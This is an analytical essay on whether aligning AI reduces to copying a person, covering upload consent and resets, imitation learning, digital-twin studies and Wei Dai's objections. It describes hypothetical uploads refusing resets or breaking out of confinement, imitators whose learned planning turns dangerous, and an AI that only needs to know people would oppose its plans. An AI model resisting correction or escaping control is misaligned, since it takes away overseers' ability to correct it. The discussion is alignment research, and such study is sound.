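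An upload of a particular volunteer is in a better position than Emma, who couldn't agree to anything before she existed. The volunteer could consent to the scan, tests and resets beforehand. She could even consent to being deceived without knowing when, as people do in some psychology experiments. However, volunteers in medical research can normally withdraw whenever they like. If an upload could refuse a reset after five years, the reset would be useless against the changes it was meant to undo. Denying it that right would bind it against its will to a promise made by somebody with five years less experience.

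How bad the resets are depends partly on what it takes for a person to survive. A police force that replaced its 1,000 officers every subjective month would delete 1.2 million copies over a century. That would mean 1.2 million deaths if each copy is a separate person, but 1.2 million lost months of memory if a person survives in her other copies. Shulman mentions a 2009 survey which asked philosophers whether you survive if a machine destroys your body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. More than a third said or leaned towards yes, and slightly fewer said or leaned towards no. Even if a government recruited only people who were sure they would survive, they could be mistaken.

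The mistreatment could also make the uploads more dangerous. If Hanson is right that segregated and enslaved people are the most likely to rebel, confining uploads and treating them as property would give even decent ones a reason to break out. Giving them the rights of other citizens would greatly weaken that reason, but an upload with the right to vote and have children could make a thousand copies of itself the night before an election, and each copy could claim a vote.

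## The reverse argument, that aligning AI reduces to copying a human

Most plans for using uploads depend on scanning a whole human brain, which nobody can yet do. In *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, Cole Wyeth thinks people might instead copy a person by training a program to imitate them. Most of the debate asks whether safe uploading requires solving AI alignment, but Wyeth suggests that a good enough copy of a person would itself be a solution to alignment, and perhaps the only one.

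### Would a copy care about its original?

Wyeth starts by observing that a faster copy of a person would be more capable than the original but want nearly the same things. He expects his own copy to keep protecting his family and trying to prevent human extinction. The match wouldn't be perfect, because he also wants to take part in this work himself, and his copy taking part might mostly but not fully satisfy that wish.

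He then defines two claims, that copying is enough for alignment and that nothing else is, and gives a weak and a strong version of each.

| | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Upload sufficiency | A typical upload cares at least a little about its original | An upload can be almost perfectly aligned with its original |
| Upload necessity | In practice it is very hard to build a smarter agent aligned with a typical person without basing it on an upload of that person | Nobody can build a perfectly aligned successor that isn't an upload |

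Wyeth is confident that weak upload sufficiency holds. If an upload had a comfortable virtual home and secure hardware, and then came to rule the world, he expects it would guard its original and look after her. A commenter objected that his values had changed over ten years, so a fast copy's values would soon change too. Wyeth answered that he still felt protective of the person he was 10 or 15 years ago and couldn't imagine wanting him dead. The commenter could easily imagine a version of himself, after hundreds of years, that he would find horrifying, and Wyeth's evidence covers only 10 or 15 years. Wyeth also suspects that even a very close alignment would eventually decay into the weak kind, or worse, unless the upload kept studying its original.

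Weak upload sufficiency is also a low standard. An upload could meet it while caring about only one person. Wyeth accepts this, because he doesn't believe in "human values" that everybody shares and wants to align each agent with one person. Weak upload sufficiency would also still be true if the upload built an improved version of itself that killed everyone, because Wyeth would call this an unintended failure by the upload.

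### Why alignment might require a copy

Wyeth illustrates upload necessity with cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI tries to serve a person without knowing her goals and treats her behaviour as evidence of them. The AI has to predict what she would want in a huge variety of situations, though it can ignore details like how she bends her wrist when she flosses. Its model of her therefore keeps growing more detailed, and he thinks it might have to become an upload. Until then, the AI should regard itself as an unfinished upload and let people correct it. Otherwise, it might act on a half-formed idea of what she wants and kill her.

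He knows of no rigorous proof for or against this. He believes it mainly because he has never seen another convincing alignment plan, although many clever people have looked for one. He also considers some apparent counterexamples. Parents care about their children, but he says the two agree partly because parents shape what their children want. Close friends understand each other by simulating each other in some detail, which he thinks supports his view. He concedes that a completely selfless altruist might be a real exception.

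Ordinary professional help seems a better counterexample. A good doctor needs only a rough idea of a patient's character to serve her, because the doctor can ask her what she wants. Asking would be harder for an AI acting in situations that nobody could explain to her. Still, the example suggests that a detailed copy is necessary only if the alignment has to be nearly exact or if the AI can no longer rely on asking.

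### How a program could learn a person

The program would learn from records of what a person did in many circumstances to predict what she does next. Her choices come partly from her values, so one good way to predict them is to reproduce the process behind them, including her values. A program that learned this process would apply her values in new situations as she would, while one that learned only a list of habits would have no basis for choosing in situations those habits didn't cover.

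Researchers disagree about whether this is safe. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) answer six arguments that a very capable imitator could cause human extinction. Several concern the possibility that part of the program might develop its own aims. Wyeth is less confident. He thinks some imitation method should be safe, but suspects that imitation by very large neural networks is unsafe unless someone solves further problems.

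One of these problems comes from Yudkowsky, who pointed out that an alien actress predicting everything you will do has to be smarter than you. Suppose a woman secretly chooses two large prime numbers, writes down their product, and then writes down the primes. She only has to do one multiplication, but someone who has seen only the product has to factor it to predict her next line, which may be beyond every computer on Earth. Training rewards accurate prediction, so it could produce something much more intelligent than the woman, and nobody would know what it would do outside its training.

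Wyeth proposes giving the program recordings from the woman's brain. If these show which primes she is thinking of, the program no longer has to factor anything. But if the recordings are too recent, the program can read off the movement she has already decided to make without learning how she decides. He would therefore begin training with recent recordings and gradually replace them with older ones, so that the program has to work out more and more of her thinking. As the recordings get older, though, the task again becomes more like predicting choices she hasn't made yet, and it's unclear whether there is a useful range in between.

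He thinks the biggest obstacle is that the recordings and other inputs must screen off the outside world, so that the program has to predict only the woman. Suppose she reads share prices from a screen that the program can't see and types them into a spreadsheet. The best predictor of her typing would then have to be excellent at forecasting the stock market, which she isn't. Wyeth would train the program in a very carefully constructed environment to prevent this, but he doesn't know how difficult that would be. A sealed room would help, but it would leave out most of the situations in which people show what they value.

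### The same behaviour from different motives

*Imitation learning considered unsafe?* describes how a program that imitates a person might go wrong even if it learns something like the person's decision process. People plan only so far ahead and settle for results that are good enough. A program might learn to plan without learning these limits. It could then behave like a person when arranging next week's meetings, but very differently if it had the chance to shape the next thousand years.

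In an earlier forum discussion of imitating humans, one participant replied that training would quickly rule out such a planner, because the people in the data never try to take over the world. The critic answered that a network may learn planning suddenly and learn the human restrictions on it only later, which would leave a dangerous period during training. Another participant added that once a program has become an agent, further training might make it better at predicting what humans do without making its own aims more human. The first reply is convincing only for a planner that acts differently from humans during training, because one that had good reason to act like a human would fit the data perfectly.

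*WBE and DRL*, on gwern's website, also proposes training networks on brain recordings, but it would use recordings from many people to capture the general method that all brains use, with little emphasis on any particular brain. The result might generalise as people do, but it would be a neuromorphic AI and wouldn't inherit one trusted person's values.

A copy that does research must also keep learning. A critic of Wyeth's plan doubted that imitation could reproduce this learning, and gave the example of a program that learns Pac-Man from players who are kind to the ghosts. If its makers then let it improve by maximising its score, it will soon stop being kind. Similarly, adding a separate learning method to an imitated researcher might undo the values the imitation had preserved. Wyeth answered that he wouldn't add one, because the program should imitate how the person learns along with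 everything else.

The critic asked whether an imitator that had watched a chess program improve from beginner to grandmaster could keep improving on its own, far beyond any human. Wyeth first said it certainly couldn't, but when he understood that the question was about future imitation methods, he said it could. Neither had an experiment to settle it. If imitators can't do this, an imitated researcher would have the same handicap as an upload that can't form new memories.

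### Running the copies, and what they cost

The earlier discussion described in more detail how people could run such copies. Several people would live in a house and take turns at a computer, and a program would learn to predict what they type in response to what they see. It would keep many hypotheses about how they decide, each with a probability. Before each action, it would estimate how much it would learn from seeing what the people did. If the estimate was above a small threshold ε, it would let them act. Otherwise it would act as it predicted they would.

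This rule gives some protection in unfamiliar situations. The expected learning is an average, over all the hypotheses, of how far each one's predictions differ from the program's overall prediction. If *w* is the probability the program gives to the true hypothesis, then whenever it acts alone,

*w* × (error of its prediction) ≤ ε, so error ≤ ε / *w*.

With ε = 0.001 and *w* = 0.1, the error is at most 0.01, which is tiny on the scale used here. But if the program gives the truth very little weight, with *w* at one in a million, the limit is 1,000, which guarantees nothing. The calculation also assumes unlimited computing power and that the truth is among the hypotheses. The proposer didn't know how to do this with real neural networks.

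The people in the house also couldn't follow everything a much faster copy did, so when it called on them they might read only its last hundred actions. The program would then learn to imitate somebody who keeps losing their memory and has to work from notes.

The proposer suggested that seven billion copies could certainly watch everyone on Earth, and that perhaps a thousand would be enough to stop others from building dangerous AI. The critic's main objection was that a less careful team would finish a dangerous AI first. The proposer had argued that any AI able to take over the world must understand people well and also learn other things, so the imitator should be ready earlier. The critic thought a dangerous AI would need only a much cruder understanding of people. It would have to know that they would oppose its plans, but not what they value or what odd habits they have. If this takes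 a quarter of the computing that a safe imitation does, the careful team needs four times as much computing power to finish at the same time. The careless team could also sell an AI that does jobs requiring little understanding of people, and spend the money on more computers. The proposer called this a good point.

Wyeth agrees that imitation would cost more than the usual approach of training a huge general model and then rewarding the behaviour developers want. If it always cost ten times more, people might still pay, because they would trust copies of themselves more than a chatbot. He guesses that the gap would grow as the systems became more capable, since brains are inefficient and can't easily improve themselves. A commenter imagines a company that uses only human copies, and a rival that builds minds able to hold a million items in working memory instead of about seven. Wyeth hopes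 that regulators would stop the rival, or that the copies would think of something. That may be too optimistic, because developers are already following the cheaper approach at a very large scale.

### How well language models imitate individuals today

Researchers have tried a cruder kind of imitation with existing language models. They give a model a person's interviews or survey answers and ask it to answer new questions as that person would. They call the result a digital twin.

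*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports on a study that divided each twin's accuracy by how accurately the person repeated their own answers two weeks later. A score of 1 means the twin matched the person's answers as closely as the person did. Twins based on interviews scored 0.83 on the General Social Survey, and adding survey answers raised this to 0.86. But a model given only demographic facts about the person scored 0.74, so the interview closed about a third of the gap between 0.74 and 1. The twins scored 0.80 on personality tests and 0.66 on economic games, in which people typically decide whether to share money or trust a stranger. The low score on the games is a bad sign for imitated uploads, because the games depend most on how people treat others.

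Another set of twins, based on 2,058 Americans' answers to hundreds of questions, scored about 0.88 on the same kind of measure. Such scores can overstate how well a twin copies its person, because many people give the same answers. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found an accuracy of 0.748 for twins given a person's full record and 0.746 for models given only demographic facts, a difference small enough to be chance. Random answers scored 0.629. The full record helped the twins tell people apart only modestly, and the twins differed from one another less than real people do.

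*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) looked for the same fault in personality tests. It gave models samples of people's writing and, in a separate test, their actual personality scores. It checked the results both on average and for people with unusually high or low scores. Many of the models stayed close to the average person. GPT-4 did best, but only for some traits. A model that calls everyone moderately kind will be badly wrong about a psychopath, even if it is nearly right about most people. It would also make it pointless to select volunteers carefully, because a copy of an exceptionally honest volunteer would be much like a copy of anyone else.

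Across six models and 17 tasks, *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) separately measures how well twins capture the differences between people on one task and how well they reproduce one person's pattern of answers across many. A single accuracy score can hide both. A copy that held power would need to get the pattern right, since a person may be scrupulous about money and careless about strangers.

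None of this tests Wyeth's own method. He warns against starting from a huge general model, because the copy might then be much smarter than the person from the beginning. But training on one person alone leaves very little data, so brain recordings would have to make up the difference. Somebody who speaks 16,000 words a day says about 230 million in 40 years, while large language models learn from trillions.

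*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) studied models trained to show a character trait in one subject area and measured how strongly it appeared in others. For each pair of areas, the relationship between the trait's strength in one and its strength in the other was nearly the same across different models, sizes and training settings. This is encouraging for the hope that kindness learned in a house with a computer would carry over to other places. But it also meant that adjusting the usual settings couldn't stop a trait from spreading without weakening it where the researchers wanted it. And they found each relationship by measuring behaviour in both areas, while nobody can measure in advance how a copy would behave when it rules the world.

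### Dai's objections

Wei Dai asked in the comments on *Alignment as uploading with more steps* why Wyeth thought that only an upload could be aligned. He suspected the answer lay in metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether they can be true. People's wishes are vague and often conflict. If there are facts about how to turn them into definite preferences, somebody could discover those facts and build an AI that acts on the resulting preferences, without copying anyone. Without such facts, the only way to find out what a person would want may be to run a copy of that person. Wyeth largely accepted the second view. He thinks a person's values are about as complicated as the person's mind, though he doubts that even one person's values always settle on a single result.

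Dai objected that philosophers disagree widely about this and probably won't agree in time. If the first view is right, a copy might lack the ability or desire to work out what it should want, and copying could then be an obstacle to perfect alignment. Wyeth answered that his plan didn't depend on the assumption, since it was enough for some of the uploads to work out their values later. This reasonably defends the plan but not upload necessity, which does seem to depend on the assumption.

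Some people also wouldn't want a copy to have power. Dai mentioned those who want to be powerful themselves, and those who would be happy for a separate Friendly AI to give everyone a good future. Wyeth had already conceded part of this in the essay, writing that a person's values may not transfer to a copy if those values refer too closely to that person. Someone who wants to win a Nobel Prize may not feel any better knowing that a program has won it.

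Dai was also scared that uploads might do terrible things with the resources of whole galaxies. Wyeth suggested choosing the first uploads for their skill at philosophy, so that they wouldn't make a misconception permanent. Dai agreed that this would relieve his fear, but replied that good philosophers are much more likely than others to be atheists, so many people would oppose handing the future to them. He also asked why the first group would upload anyone else once it had power. Wyeth couldn't promise that it would, but said that if he were in the first group, he would try to have many like-minded people in the second and wouldn't try to rule alone. He hoped that good government would prevent the worst abuses, but admitted that humanity's record is poor, since factory farms exist despite laws against cruelty to animals.

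### Which direction the argument supports

If upload sufficiency is true, aligning a somewhat more capable AI with one person reduces to copying that person, because the copy is already the aligned agent. The weak version implies only that the copy won't want its original dead, while the strong version implies that it will serve the original faithfully, at least as long as it doesn't drift. Neither version gives a Friendly AI, because both concern loyalty to one person and don't cover what happens when the copy improves itself.

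Wyeth's claims of upload necessity concern an AI aligned with a particular person, so they don't show that every aligned AI requires an upload. An AI could be good for humanity, for instance by protecting people's health and freedom, without matching anybody's values exactly. If every aligned AI did require an upload, people who built a Friendly AI from scratch would have to produce one along the way and then make it superintelligent, just like a team that started with a scan. The equivalence claim would then be true apart from the difficulty of making the copy, whether or not anyone needed a theory of exact preference.

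The argument covers an unenhanced upload that runs faster than its original. Wyeth is happy for it to write ordinary software tools that it understands, but doubts that these would be enough to compete with other AI. Eventually it would have to improve its own mind, which he says requires some solution to the tiling problem of how an agent can build a more capable successor and have good reason to trust that the successor will keep the same goals. He would like uploads to work on this at perhaps a hundred times today's speed while everyone else pauses the more dangerous kinds of AI research. Without a pause, uploads would have to learn to improve themselves while competing, which he thinks would be very hard.
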